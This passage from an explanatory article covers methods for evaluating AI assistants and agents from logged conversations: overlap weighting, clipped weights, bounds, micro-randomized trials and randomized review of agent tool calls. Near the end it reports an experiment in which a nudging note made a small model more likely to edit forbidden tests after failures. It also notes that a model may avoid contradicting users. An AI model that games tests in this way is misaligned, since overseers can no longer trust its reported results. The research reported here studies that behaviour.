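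Jiang and colleagues could not use the large existing collection of conversations in which human agents booked flights as their log. Those agents nearly always booked the right ticket, so the conversations contained little evidence about what happens when a chatbot makes mistakes.

### Learned world models for agents

A world model predicts what the environment will do next, so an analyst can run a new policy inside it. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained such models on logged episodes of language-model agents. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates a compressed version of the next observation, and the two alternate until the task ends. A separate part of the model predicts the score.

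The tasks were answering questions, doing simulated science experiments, completing household chores described in text, and shopping on a test website. To vary each agent's ability, the researchers replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real test environment and compared the actual ranking with the predicted one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

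| Method | Mean rank correlation over six settings | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalized weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted value function | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The weighting methods failed even though the researchers gave them the logging model's probabilities. When half of the actions were random, whole-episode weights ranged over 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Some apparent successes of self-normalized weighting were rounding artefacts.

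The results are promising for ranking agents, but each setting had only five versions to rank, except one, which had ten. In one of the household settings, the 95% interval for the world model's correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. It is also easier to tell an agent from a version that acts randomly most of the time than to tell two good assistants apart. The study didn't test whether the predicted scores themselves were accurate.

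An assistant's environment is a person, who is harder to predict than a test website. Liu and colleagues trained their own text representation because ordinary embeddings can miss the difference that a "not" makes, and that design choice would still carry over to assistants.

### Users who leave or return

Some conversations end before the outcome is known. Suppose the assistant corrects 1,000 high-risk users once, and 600 of them insist on their plan anyway. Half of those 600 come to harm and none of the others do, so the true harm rate is 30%. If 40% of the insistent users and 10% of the others leave before the log records an outcome, 180 of the remaining 720 users come to harm, and the observed rate is 25%.

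Robins and colleagues treat staying as another decision in the sequence. They divide each remaining user's weight by the probability of staying so far, given that user's history. The 360 remaining insistent users then represent 600, the 360 others represent 400, and the estimate returns to 30%. This correction again relies on the missing-at-random assumption, which fails if users who have secretly decided to stop their medicine are more likely to leave than others with the same transcript.

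The result is also an estimate of what would happen if nobody left. If corrections drive users away, that is part of the corrections' effect, and a company choosing a policy should count it. For harm outside the chat, it is better to measure the outcome for everyone, including those who left.

The method of Robins and colleagues also assumes that people who leave never return, but users of an assistant often come back the next day. An analyst can instead follow each user for a fixed period, say 28 days, and include absences in the history. The assistant can't intervene under either policy while the user is away, so that time contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. The target policy should therefore specify the assistant's actions only for times when the user is present. Following users across absences requires a log that links each user's conversations. Otherwise, a returning user looks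 like a new one whom the assistant has never corrected.

### Several conversations from one user

Conversations with the same person tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes $m$ conversations and the outcomes of any two from the same user have correlation $r$, the variance of a simple average is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be if all the conversations were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, 100,000 conversations, five from each of 20,000 users, provide about as much information as 71,000 independent ones, and 100 conversations from a single user provide about as much as nine.

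The analyst can use every turn to fit the propensities but should calculate uncertainty at the user level. One way is to add up each user's terms in the estimator and measure how much these totals vary between users. Another is to resample whole users in a bootstrap. Both can fail if a few very large weights dominate the estimate.

Memory between conversations is a bigger problem than similarity. Suppose each of the 20,000 users has five conversations of 10 turns, with the same intervention rates of 1% and 5%. If earlier conversations don't affect later ones, the analyst can weight each conversation separately, and the effective sample size is about 22,000 before allowing for similarity. If users or the assistant remember earlier corrections, an outcome after the fifth conversation depends on all 50 turns. The log then contains only 20,000 histories of 50 turns each, and the effective sample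 size is about 11.

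## Narrower questions, bounded weights and ranges of answers

In the constructed example, 95 corrected conversations have to represent 95,000 routine ones, and no estimator can make them more informative. An analyst can instead ask a narrower question, limit the weights, or report a range of possible effects. Each option has a drawback that readers can easily miss because the result looks like any other estimate.

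### Averages over other groups of users

The average effect counts every conversation equally. Other averages count conversations in proportion to some function $h(x)$ of their context:

$$\tau_h=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(X)\,\tau(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(X)]}.$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the effect in context $x$. To estimate $\tau_h$, the analyst gives each conversation with an intervention the weight $h(x)/e(x)$ and each of the others the weight $h(x)/(1-e(x))$. *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (2025) lists the functions behind the first three effects in this table, which applies them to the constructed example:

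| Effect | $h(x)$ | Weight on routine conversations | True value (points) | 95% interval centred on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $1$ | 95% | −1.45 | −3.4 to +0.5 |
| On the treated | $e(x)$ | 9% | −9.2 | −12.2 to −6.3 |
| Overlap-weighted | $e(x)(1-e(x))$ | 11% | −9.0 | −11.9 to −6.2 |
| Trimmed | 1 if $0.05\le e(x)\le 0.95$, otherwise 0 | 0% | −10 | −13.2 to −6.8 |

The effect on the treated covers only the conversations in which the assistant corrected the user. An auditor can use it to judge whether past corrections helped, and here 1,095 corrections prevented about 101 harmful outcomes. The estimate compares corrected users with similar uncorrected ones, who are plentiful, so it never divides by a tiny propensity. The effect remains identifiable even if the assistant never corrects some kinds of user, because it excludes those users.

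With overlap weighting, each conversation's weight is the probability of the action the assistant did not take. In the example, corrected users get a weight of 0.8 if high-risk and 0.999 if routine, while uncorrected users get 0.2 and 0.001. Both groups then contain the equivalent of 800 high-risk and 95 routine conversations. No weight can exceed 1, and the effective sample size of the corrected group rises from 105 to 1,090.

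Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use It* that this choice of $h$ gives the smallest variance. The proof assumes that outcomes vary equally in every context. Here they vary far more among high-risk users, and the overlap-weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.97 for the average effect. But the overlap-weighted effect is about six times its standard error, while the average effect is only one and a half times its standard error. The overlap-weighted estimate also rests on about 300 harmful outcomes among corrected users instead of mostly on one, so its interval is much more trustworthy.

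Some analysts estimate the overlap-weighted effect without meaning to. Lu and colleagues cite proofs that a linear regression which adjusts for the propensity recovers this effect even if its model of the outcome is wrong. With only two types of conversation, adjusting for the risk mark is equivalent to adjusting for the propensity. The earlier regression therefore estimated the overlap-weighted effect correctly, even though its estimate of a 9.05-point fall was far from the average of 1.45.

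Trimming requires a threshold. In the example, any threshold between 0.1% and 20% gives a fall of 10 points, and any lower one gives 1.45. Lu and colleagues object that analysts often pick thresholds ad hoc and different ones can lead to different conclusions, a problem that overlap weighting avoids. But the group left after trimming here is simply the high-risk conversations, while the overlap-weighted group is a mixture that nobody would have chosen in advance.

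None of the three narrower effects shows what correcting routine users would do. Suppose correcting them raised their rate of harm by 1 point instead of lowering it by 1. The overlap-weighted effect would shrink only slightly, from a fall of 9.0 points to a fall of 8.8, but correcting everyone would now raise the overall rate of harm by 0.45 points.

The effect on the treated and the overlap-weighted effect also depend on the logging policy. If the assistant had corrected 2% of routine users instead of 0.1%, the overlap-weighted effect would have been a fall of 3.7 points, even with the same users and reactions. A company that compares this effect between two model versions may therefore mistake a change in how often the assistant intervenes for a change in how well its interventions work.

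### Slightly more interventions

Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes asking what would happen if everyone became somewhat more likely to receive the intervention. The new policy multiplies the odds of intervening by a number $\delta$, which changes the propensity to

$$q(x)=\frac{\delta e(x)}{\delta e(x)+1-e(x)}.$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a 5% chance becomes 7.3% and a 1% chance becomes 1.5%. A propensity of 0 or 1 stays where it is, so the method doesn't need overlap at all. For a single decision, the predicted rate of harm is

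$$\psi(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(X)\,m(X,1)+(1-q(X))\,m(X,0)\bigr],$$

where $m(x,1)$ and $m(x,0)$ are the rates of harm with and without correction. If $\delta$ is above 1, no importance weight exceeds $\delta$. Kennedy recommends trying a range of values, which gives these results in the constructed example if the analyst knows the propensities:

| Odds multiplied by | High-risk users corrected | Routine users corrected | Harmful outcomes prevented per 100,000 (95% interval) |
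|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.2% | 68 (46 to 89) |
| 16 | 80% | 1.6% | 314 (213 to 415) |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 50% | 872 (−86 to 1,831) |

The estimates in the first two rows are precise because nearly all the extra benefit comes from high-risk users. In the last row, the new policy corrects half of the routine users, so the estimate again depends on the 95 routine corrections in the log.

Small shifts help even more in long conversations. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) recommends them there because overlap is more likely to fail over several decisions. For the earlier policy that intervenes at 1% of turns, raising the rate to 5% left an effective sample size of about 1/1,800 of the log after 50 turns. Multiplying the odds of intervening by 1.5 instead leaves about 88%.

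Kennedy concedes that these effects are "more descriptive than prescriptive". A company would rarely multiply everyone's odds of being corrected by the same number. It is more likely to adopt a rule, such as correcting all high-risk users. An incremental effect can show that somewhat more of the assistant's present behaviour would reduce harm, but not which rule is best.

### Clipped and shrunken weights

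An analyst who wants to keep the original question can limit the weights instead. Clipping replaces every weight $w$ above a cap $\lambda$ with the cap:

$$\hat w=\min(w,\lambda).$$

A cap of 50 cuts the routine weight from 1,000 to 50 and leaves the high-risk weight at 5. With plain weighting, the corrected conversations then represent about 1,548 harmful outcomes per 100,000 instead of 2,450. The estimated effect becomes a fall of 2.35 percentage points instead of 1.45, so clipping adds a bias of 0.9 points.

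In exchange, the standard error drops from 0.98 to 0.12 points, and the root mean squared error improves slightly, from 0.98 to 0.91. But a 95% interval would run from about −2.6 to −2.1 and miss the true effect in almost every log. Clipping can therefore be reasonable when someone needs one best guess, but it is dangerous if they also need to know how wrong that guess might be.

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, combine limited weights with an outcome model $\hat m$. The bias is then

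$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat w-w)(Y-\hat m(X,A))\bigr],$$

which is zero if the model is right. If it is wrong, the estimate loses much of the protection that the weights gave it. With the earlier outcome model that ignores risk and a cap of 50, the estimated rate of harm under universal correction would be 26.4%, while the unclipped estimator gives the correct 2.45% on average. Even a sensible model has to learn the rate for corrected routine users from the same 95 conversations.

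Su and colleagues derive clipping as the best way to limit weights when the analyst assumes nothing about the quality of the outcome model. If the analyst expects the model to be fairly accurate, their derivation leads to a different formula:

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda w}{w^2+\lambda}.$$

This shrinks the largest weights the most. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, a weight of 5 barely changes but a weight of 1,000 falls to about 10. No weight can exceed 50, the same limit as in the clipping example, but the estimate relies even more on the outcome model in routine conversations.

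They choose $\lambda$ by estimating the variance and the possible bias for several values and taking the one with the smallest variance plus squared bias. They tested this in 108 settings built from nine classification data sets. A cautious version, which added a safety margin to the estimated bias, clearly did best when outcomes were fixed but much worse when they were random. The version without the margin did well in both cases, so they recommend it. Neither weight formula was better throughout. With the best possible $\lambda$ and a fitted outcome model, clipping was significantly better in about half of the settings and the other formula in just over a quarter.

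This tuning can't detect a bias that doesn't show up in the log. If no corrected routine user in the log came to harm, plain weighting gives the same estimate with a cap of 50 as without one. The estimated bias is then zero, so nothing in the procedure counts against clipping.

### Safe estimation when both models are wrong

A doubly robust estimate can be much worse than either of its ingredients. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, prevent this by limiting the final estimate instead of the individual weights. They write the doubly robust estimate of a mean, such as the rate of harm under universal correction, as

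$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}=\hat\mu_{\text{model}}+\hat\mu_{\text{weight}}-C,\qquad C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A_i\,\hat m(X_i,1)}{\hat e(X_i)}.$$

If $C$ falls more than a chosen slack $s$ outside the range between the outcome model's estimate and the weighted estimate, they move it back to a distance $s$ from the range. The error of the result is then at most $s$ more than the larger of the two estimates' errors.

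In an earlier case, the estimated propensity of routine users was 0.02% instead of 0.1%, and the outcome model predicted harm for 1.2% of them after a correction instead of 1%. The true harm rate under universal correction is 2.45%. The outcome model alone gives 2.64%, weighting alone gives 6.25%, and the doubly robust estimate is 1.69%. With no slack, the safe estimate is 2.64%, so its error is 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.76 for the doubly robust estimate.

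Testa and colleagues repeated Kang and Schafer's simulation, in which both models are wrong. With 1,000 people per sample, their method reduced the root mean squared error from 77.6 to 2.2, but the outcome model alone had an error of 1.7. The share of 95% intervals that contained the truth rose from 72% to 97%, partly because the intervals were still as wide as before, averaging 43.5, which is far wider than the estimator's typical error required.

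The method's weak point is its slack. Testa and colleagues suggest a default of $s=\sigma_Y\log(n)/n^{1/4}$, where $\sigma_Y$ is a measure of the outcome's scale. If $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of harm, the slack in the constructed example is about 12 percentage points, so the method would leave the estimate of 1.69% unchanged. In the simulation, the same formula would give a slack of about 45, which is too large to produce the reported improvement, so that improvement seems to come from a smaller slack. With no slack, the method can discard good doubly robust estimates along with bad ones.

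It also can't help when both simple estimates are wrong in the same way, as they are if the log lacks the risk mark.

### Policies the log never tried

Clipping does not help where the assistant never intervenes, because there are no weights to clip. Plain weighting counts the outcomes of untried actions as zero, which made universal correction look too safe in the earlier case with no routine corrections. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that this error depends on where zero lies on the outcome scale. If zero meant harm, untried corrections would look harmful instead.

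They compare three remedies:

- forbid any action that the logging policy never took in that context;
- fill in the missing outcomes, either with a model's predictions or with the worst possible value;
- consider only policies that rarely take untried actions.

The last remedy is to bound the error. Suppose that the assistant has never corrected a routine user, and the company considers correcting all high-risk users and 1% of routine ones. Untried corrections would make up 0.95% of the new policy's decisions, so the predicted rate of harm can be wrong by at most 0.95 percentage points, apart from sampling error. The company can estimate this share without knowing which contexts lack support, because the average importance weight falls short of 1 by the same 0.95%.

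In tests on image classification and credit-card data, the two best methods were limiting the policies and using a doubly robust estimator. Forbidding untried actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. When the researchers weakened the outcome model by removing some of its inputs, the doubly robust estimator did worse, but limiting the policies was unaffected because it uses no outcome model.

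Schweisthal and colleagues adapt this remedy to written replies. They sort replies into groups and let the new policy choose a group only if the old system produced it with at least some minimum probability. To write a reply, they run the old system until it produces one from the chosen group. A group with a propensity of 0.1% would take about 1,000 attempts, so the minimum probability limits computation as well as error.

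### Worst-case ranges

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, keep the average effect as the question but give up on a single answer. They choose a threshold $c$ and estimate outcomes only where the propensity is far enough from 0 or 1:

$$\psi(c)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[m(X,1)\,\mathbf{1}\{e(X)>c\}-m(X,0)\,\mathbf{1}\{e(X)<1-c\}\bigr].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The missing rates of harm can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the average effect must satisfy

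$$\psi(c)-P(e(X)\ge 1-c)\;\le\;\tau\;\le\;\psi(c)+P(e(X)\le c).$$

The width of this range equals the share of conversations that trimming would remove. In the constructed example with a threshold of 5%, that share is 95%, and the range runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 92.6. The range is useless for a decision, but it accurately describes what the analyst can learn from the log about universal correction after setting the routine corrections aside.

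The method works much better for small gaps. Suppose the company asks only about high-risk users, and the assistant never corrects the 5% of them who write in a certain language. If, without a correction, these users come to harm at the same rate as other high-risk users, then correction lowers the rate of harm among all high-risk users by between 6.5 and 11.5 percentage points. Correction therefore helps on average, even if it would harm every user who writes in that language.

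A lower threshold narrows the range but increases the sampling error, because the estimate relies on more conversations with extreme propensities. Susmann and colleagues therefore let the analyst fix a list of thresholds in advance and report the tightest interval they produce together. They widen every interval a little to account for the search. With 162 combinations of settings, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rose to about 2.1. For estimation, they replace the sharp threshold with a smooth one, which makes the range slightly wider.

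The worst case is often absurd, since nobody expects a correction to harm every routine user. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, tighten the range by assuming that similar contexts have similar outcomes:

$$|m(x_1,1)-m(x_2,1)|\le L\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two contexts and $L$ is the limit on how fast the outcome can change with distance. Suppose that an assistant corrects only users with a risk score of at least 0.5, and that 20% of corrected users at 0.5 come to harm. If the rate can change by at most 5 points for each 0.1 of the score, then between 15% and 25% of users at 0.4 would come to harm if corrected, and between 0% and 45% of users at 0. Khan and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with different values of $L$, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it. For conversations, the choice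 of distance is just as important, because ordinary embeddings can place a sentence and its negation close together.

An analyst can also assume a limit on how much the effect itself varies between groups. Suppose again that the assistant never corrects routine users, and that the effect on them differs from the 10-point fall among high-risk users by at most $k$ points. Only 2% of routine users come to harm without a correction, so their rate can't fall by more than 2 points and $k$ must be at least 8. With $k=9$, the average effect is a fall of between 1.45 and 2.4 points. With $k=12$, it lies between a fall of 2.4 points and a rise of 1.4. Correction is certain to reduce harm on average only if $k$ is below about 10.5, and an analyst can't tell from the log whether it is. Assuming instead that correction never raises the rate of harm puts the average fall between 0.5 and 2.4 points, but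 that assumes much of what a company would want to prove.

### Sound practice or evasion?

Statisticians disagree about whether changing the population is a legitimate response to poor overlap. The best argument for it comes from medicine. If doctors give nearly every patient of some kind the same treatment, they have little doubt about what to do, so new evidence matters most for patients who might reasonably get either treatment. Randomized trials also recruit such patients. Lu and colleagues add that an analyst can describe the overlap-weighted group in a table before looking at any outcomes, then judge whether that group is worth studying. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014), which introduced overlap weights, presents them as a way to find the question that the data can best answer.

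Susmann and colleagues reply that this abandons the question the researcher set out to answer. The new group can also be hard to describe when it depends on many variables. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out that trimming and overlap weighting change the quantity being estimated whenever the effect differs between people. Reporting a wide range at least shows readers that the log can't answer the original question, a fact that a precise answer to a different question may hide.

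The medical argument is weaker for assistants. A doctor's propensity of 20% may reflect real doubt about the best treatment, but a language model's may reflect only random word choice. A propensity of 0.1% for correcting routine users may arise because the model has learned not to contradict people, rather than because anyone has judged those corrections unnecessary.

A better defence of narrowing the population is that sometimes the decision concerns only the narrower group. A company considering a rule for high-risk users needs the effect on those users, and would need it even if overlap were perfect. For that company, the fall of 10 points is the right answer. If the company used the same figure to justify correcting everyone, the critics would be right to call it evasive.

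### Choosing a repair before seeing the result

An analyst who tries every repair on the constructed example could report a fall of 1.45, 2.35, 9.0 or 10 points from the same log. To avoid choosing by result, the analyst should settle the method while the outcomes are still hidden:

1. Write down the decision, the users it affects and the policy it would replace.
2. Count the interventions in each kind of context, and separate contexts where they are rare from those where a rule makes them impossible.
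3. If the decision concerns only contexts with enough interventions, define that group by a recorded fact, such as the risk mark, and estimate the effect there.
4. If the decision is whether to intervene slightly more or less often, estimate an incremental effect and fix the values of $\delta$.
5. If the decision also affects contexts with few or no interventions, plan to report a range, and justify any limit on outcomes or effects from evidence outside the log.
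6. Fix every threshold, cap and slack, or a list of values with a correction for trying them all.

After unlocking the outcomes, the analyst should report the unrepaired estimate of the original effect next to the planned one, or state that the original effect can't be identified from the log. Lu and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, because a large gap between the average and overlap-weighted effects suggests both poor overlap and varying effects. In the example, readers could see from the gap between 1.45 and 9.0 points that the precise estimate is not very informative about routine users.

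## Randomized interventions, natural experiments and replayed conversations

In the constructed example, the log provides little evidence about how corrections affect routine users because the assistant rarely corrects them. A company can collect more evidence by randomizing some of the corrections. If it has not done so, natural experiments such as a staggered update sometimes provide similar evidence, and replaying logged conversations can answer part of the question.

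### What a little randomization buys

Suppose the company wants to detect the true effect among routine users, a fall in harm from 2% to 1%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that 80% of such studies would find a statistically significant effect. If $e$ is the chance of a correction and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the harm rates with and without one, the number of conversations needed is about

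$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{e}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-e}\right].$$

| Chance of a correction | Conversations needed | Corrections among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the log | 778,000 | 780 |
| 1% | 79,000 | 790 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 950 |
| 50%, a coin flip | 4,600 | 2,300 |

Most of the gain in precision from randomizing comes at correction probabilities well below 50%. For the same precision, a 10% probability requires about twice as many conversations as a 50% probability but less than half as many corrections, which matters if corrections annoy people. If the assistant had corrected a random 10% of the 95,000 routine users, the standard error of the estimated effect on them would have been 0.11 percentage points instead of 1.02.

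Randomization also removes confounding, because nothing about the user can influence the draw. A separate component would make the draw and then instruct the model whether to correct the user. The log has to include the draw because the model may not follow the instruction. If the model does not follow a tenth of the instructions to correct, comparing users by what the model wrote could bring confounding back. Comparing them by the draw avoids this, but the measured effect shrinks to 0.9 points, and a coin-flip study needs about 5,900 conversations instead of 4,600.

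### Micro-randomized trials

A micro-randomized trial randomizes each person repeatedly, at every moment when an intervention might be useful, whereas an ordinary trial randomizes each person once. Health researchers developed the design for apps that send prompts. In a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, each participant could be randomized up to 210 times in 42 days, according to the review *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*.

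The outcome usually follows soon after each decision. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, gives the example of an app for people quitting smoking. After each short survey about the urge to smoke, the app sends a prompt with probability 0.5, and the researchers record whether the person smokes in the next three hours. The app never sends a prompt to someone who is driving, so the trial estimates the effect only for moments when a prompt is possible. Likewise, nothing can be randomized during the pause after Claude's crisis banner.

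The usual estimand is the causal excursion effect. For decision $t$ it is

$$\beta_t=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},1)-Y_t(\bar A_{t-1},0)\bigr],$$

where $\bar A_{t-1}$ stands for the earlier random decisions and $Y_t$ for the outcome soon after decision $t$. It compares intervening now with not intervening now, averaged over whatever the trial did before. The answer therefore depends on the trial's own rate of intervention. A user whom the assistant has already corrected five times that day may ignore the sixth correction. Fresh and Shin call the result of randomizing a message in mid-conversation a local effect for a similar reason, since it describes only the histories in which the randomization took place.

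A health app sends prompts on its own schedule, but users decide when to open an assistant. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) handled user-chosen timing in a psychotherapy class by randomizing whenever a student finished a practice session with a simulated client. The software chose one of four follow-up activities, each with a probability of 25%. Students started sessions when they liked, so some were randomized more often than others. In a trial of an assistant, heavy users would likewise dominate the average unless the analyst weighted users equally.

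Repeated randomization makes efficient use of each person because the same user is observed both with and without the intervention. A stubborn user will have some conversations with a correction and some without, so the user's stubbornness affects both sides of the comparison. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) covers sample sizes for yes-or-no outcomes such as harm. The design is less suited to slow effects. If the assistant corrects a user on Monday but not on Tuesday, the trial can't measure how six months of corrections would affect that person's judgment. To measure that, the company would have to keep each user in the same group for six months.

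### Trials that don't withhold help

Deciding by coin flip whether to show a helpline in conversations about suicide would withhold it from half of the people who might need it. That is hard to justify when a team has good reason to think the helpline works and the harm can't be undone. The objection is weaker if nobody knows whether an intervention helps, or if most people don't receive it now. In the constructed example, the assistant corrects only 20% of high-risk users, so it would correct more of them under a coin flip.

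It would also add little precision. Detecting the 10-point effect among high-risk users takes about 1,060 conversations at the log's rate of correction and about 710 if a coin flip decides who is corrected. Randomization is most valuable among routine users, for whom a missing correction matters least. The main reason to randomize in high-risk conversations is to remove confounding, and several designs do this while still helping everyone who would normally get help.

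The assistant can randomly vary the wording of an intervention. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomly chose which of five systems would write each participant's daily message, so everyone got a message every day. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, the protocol for a trial of the mental-health chatbot Wysa, notes that researchers can also randomize an intervention's language, its timing or the rule that triggers it. But differences between two kinds of help tend to be small. If 30% of high-risk users are harmed with one wording and 27% with another, detecting the difference takes about 7,100 conversations, ten times as many as comparing correction with no correction. Such a trial also can't show whether either wording is better than no intervention.

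Experiments can randomize timing as well as content. *Personalizing digital mental health* sent text messages for 60 days. Each day it randomly chose one of seven options, including no message, and one of three time slots, then asked people to rate their mood three hours later. An assistant could randomize whether it shows a helpline number immediately or after a sentence of acknowledgment. This would measure only the effect of the order, which is much less than the effect of showing the number at all.

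A third option is to randomize only uncertain cases. Suppose a classifier shows a crisis banner when its score reaches 0.8. The company could keep the threshold at 0.8 for a random half of its users and lower it to 0.7 for the rest. Everyone who would have seen the banner still sees it, and so do some borderline users. If the lower threshold raises the share of users who see the banner by 2 percentage points and lowers the overall rate of harm by 0.1 points, the banner reduces harm among those borderline users by 5 points. This assumes that the threshold affects users only through the banner.

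*Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) analyses this design and allows for people changing their behaviour in response to the threshold. For example, users who learn which phrases trigger a banner may start to avoid them. Randomizing the threshold captures that reaction as part of the policy's effect, while comparing users just above and just below a fixed threshold can miss it.

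### Randomized review of an agent's actions

Sawarni and colleagues randomized interventions on AI agents instead of on people. In their main experiment, an agent handled customer service for a simulated shop, with a language model playing the customers. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, such as looking up an order or cancelling it, a coin flip decided whether the call went ahead or a stronger model reviewed it first. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The outcome was whether the agent completed the task.

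The researchers define three effects, which differ in what happens at other decisions. They call the effect of a single decision a "blip":

| Effect | Question about order cancellations | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomized continuation | What does reviewing this cancellation change? | Coin flips continue |
| Blip with no-treatment continuation | What does reviewing this cancellation change if it is the last review? | None afterwards |
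| Policy gain | What does reviewing every cancellation change, compared with never reviewing anything? | None of other calls |

The first effect is the easiest to estimate. The researchers used a cross-fitted doubly robust estimator with the known assignment probability of 50%, so a poor outcome model couldn't bias the result.

The other two are harder because few runs happen to follow the policy in question. In a run with ten tool calls, the coin flips match any particular policy about once in 1,024 times. Instead of weighting those few runs, the researchers fitted a model of the blip $b(h;\pi)$, the effect of a review after history $h$ if policy $\pi$ governs all later reviews. The model used features such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call had failed. The policy's success rate is then

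$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y+\sum_t\{\pi(H_t)-A_t\}\,b(H_t;\pi)\right].$$

Here $\pi(H_t)$ is 1 if the policy would review the call, and $A_t$ is 1 if the coin flip led to a review. Only decisions where the two differ change the sum. Suppose that in one run the coin flips led to a review of an order lookup but not a cancellation, and the policy would have done the reverse. If reviewing the lookup raises success by 2 points and reviewing the cancellation raises it by 6, the run's outcome goes up by 6 − 2 = 4 points.

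The researchers estimated the blips using g-estimation. For each decision, this method first removes the effects of later reviews that departed from the policy. It then finds the effects that, once subtracted from the outcome, leave it unrelated to the current coin flip among runs with the same history. The method uses every run, but its estimates are right only if the model of the blips is right.

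They tested this with an agent based on GPT-5 nano. They used 2,280 randomized runs to predict the gains of nine policies, each of which reviewed only one type of call. Then they ran each policy directly 456 times. The predicted and direct gains were positive for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the predicted 95% interval for eight of them.

That is encouraging, but the test is not very strict. A comparison between two groups of 456 independent runs can be off by up to 6.5 percentage points either way, so it would miss modest errors in the predictions. Randomizing does reduce the number of runs needed, because the same randomized runs can be reused for new policies of the same kind. The nine direct tests took 4,104 runs, and each further policy would need another 456.

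The effect of review varied a good deal between types of call. With GPT-5 nano, review helped with cancelling orders and changing items, but the intervals for payment changes included zero. With Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on lookups as a whole but helped when the agent looked up account details. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised GPT-5 nano's score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). These calls were one of 49 groups, and the intervals aren't adjusted for that many comparisons, so two or three groups would look significant by chance even if review had no effect.

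A third experiment randomized a harmful intervention. After failed attempts at a coding task, a small Qwen model received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The harmful note raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure and by 9.4 points (interval 2.9 to 15.9) when the model had one attempt left. The estimated effect was therefore larger when the note came later, although the intervals overlap.

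All the agents were fairly weak, and no real customers took part. Another obstacle to copying the design for corrections is that someone has to detect a mistaken belief before randomizing whether to correct it, whereas a tool call is easy to recognize. Sawarni and colleagues call this an open problem. If a classifier missed half of the mistaken beliefs, the trial would still be valid for the ones it detected, but those might be the most obvious ones.

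### Agent Arena

Arena, a company whose website lets people use and compare AI models, randomizes on a much larger scale. Its Agent Arena treats an agent as a set of components, such as the main model, the tools and the system prompt, and is designed to choose each one independently at random for every session. So far only the main model varies. In one week, people gave these agents 160,480 tasks.

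The first version of the ranking, from June 2026, averages five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success;
- whether praise outnumbers complaints;
- whether the agent carries out the user's corrections;
- how quickly it recovers from failed commands;
- whether it calls tools that don't exist.

A model's effect on a signal is its expected result minus the expected result of a model drawn from a fixed baseline mix, typically with all models equally likely. Arena estimates it with a self-normalized estimator. Let $M_i$ be the model in session $i$, $p_i$ the probability with which Arena chose it, and $q(M_i)$ its share of the baseline mix. With only the main model varying, the effect of model $j$ can be written as

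$$\hat\tau_j=\frac{\sum_{i:M_i=j}Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i:M_i=j}1/p_i}-\frac{\sum_i q(M_i)\,Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i q(M_i)/p_i}.$$

Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, because new models keep arriving. It announced revised signals and a new index on November 18, 2026.

The random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but each model's effect is measured against the average, so it depends on which other models are included. If three models in an equal mix succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions, the best has an effect of +10 points. If a fourth model that succeeds in 10% joins the mix in equal share, the best model's effect becomes +20, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Two of the signals also exist only after something has gone wrong. A model that makes fewer mistakes gets fewer corrections from users, and the remaining ones may concern harder problems. Comparing models only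 on sessions with a correction therefore adjusts for something that happened after the intervention, and randomizing the models doesn't prevent the resulting bias.

### Natural experiments in existing logs

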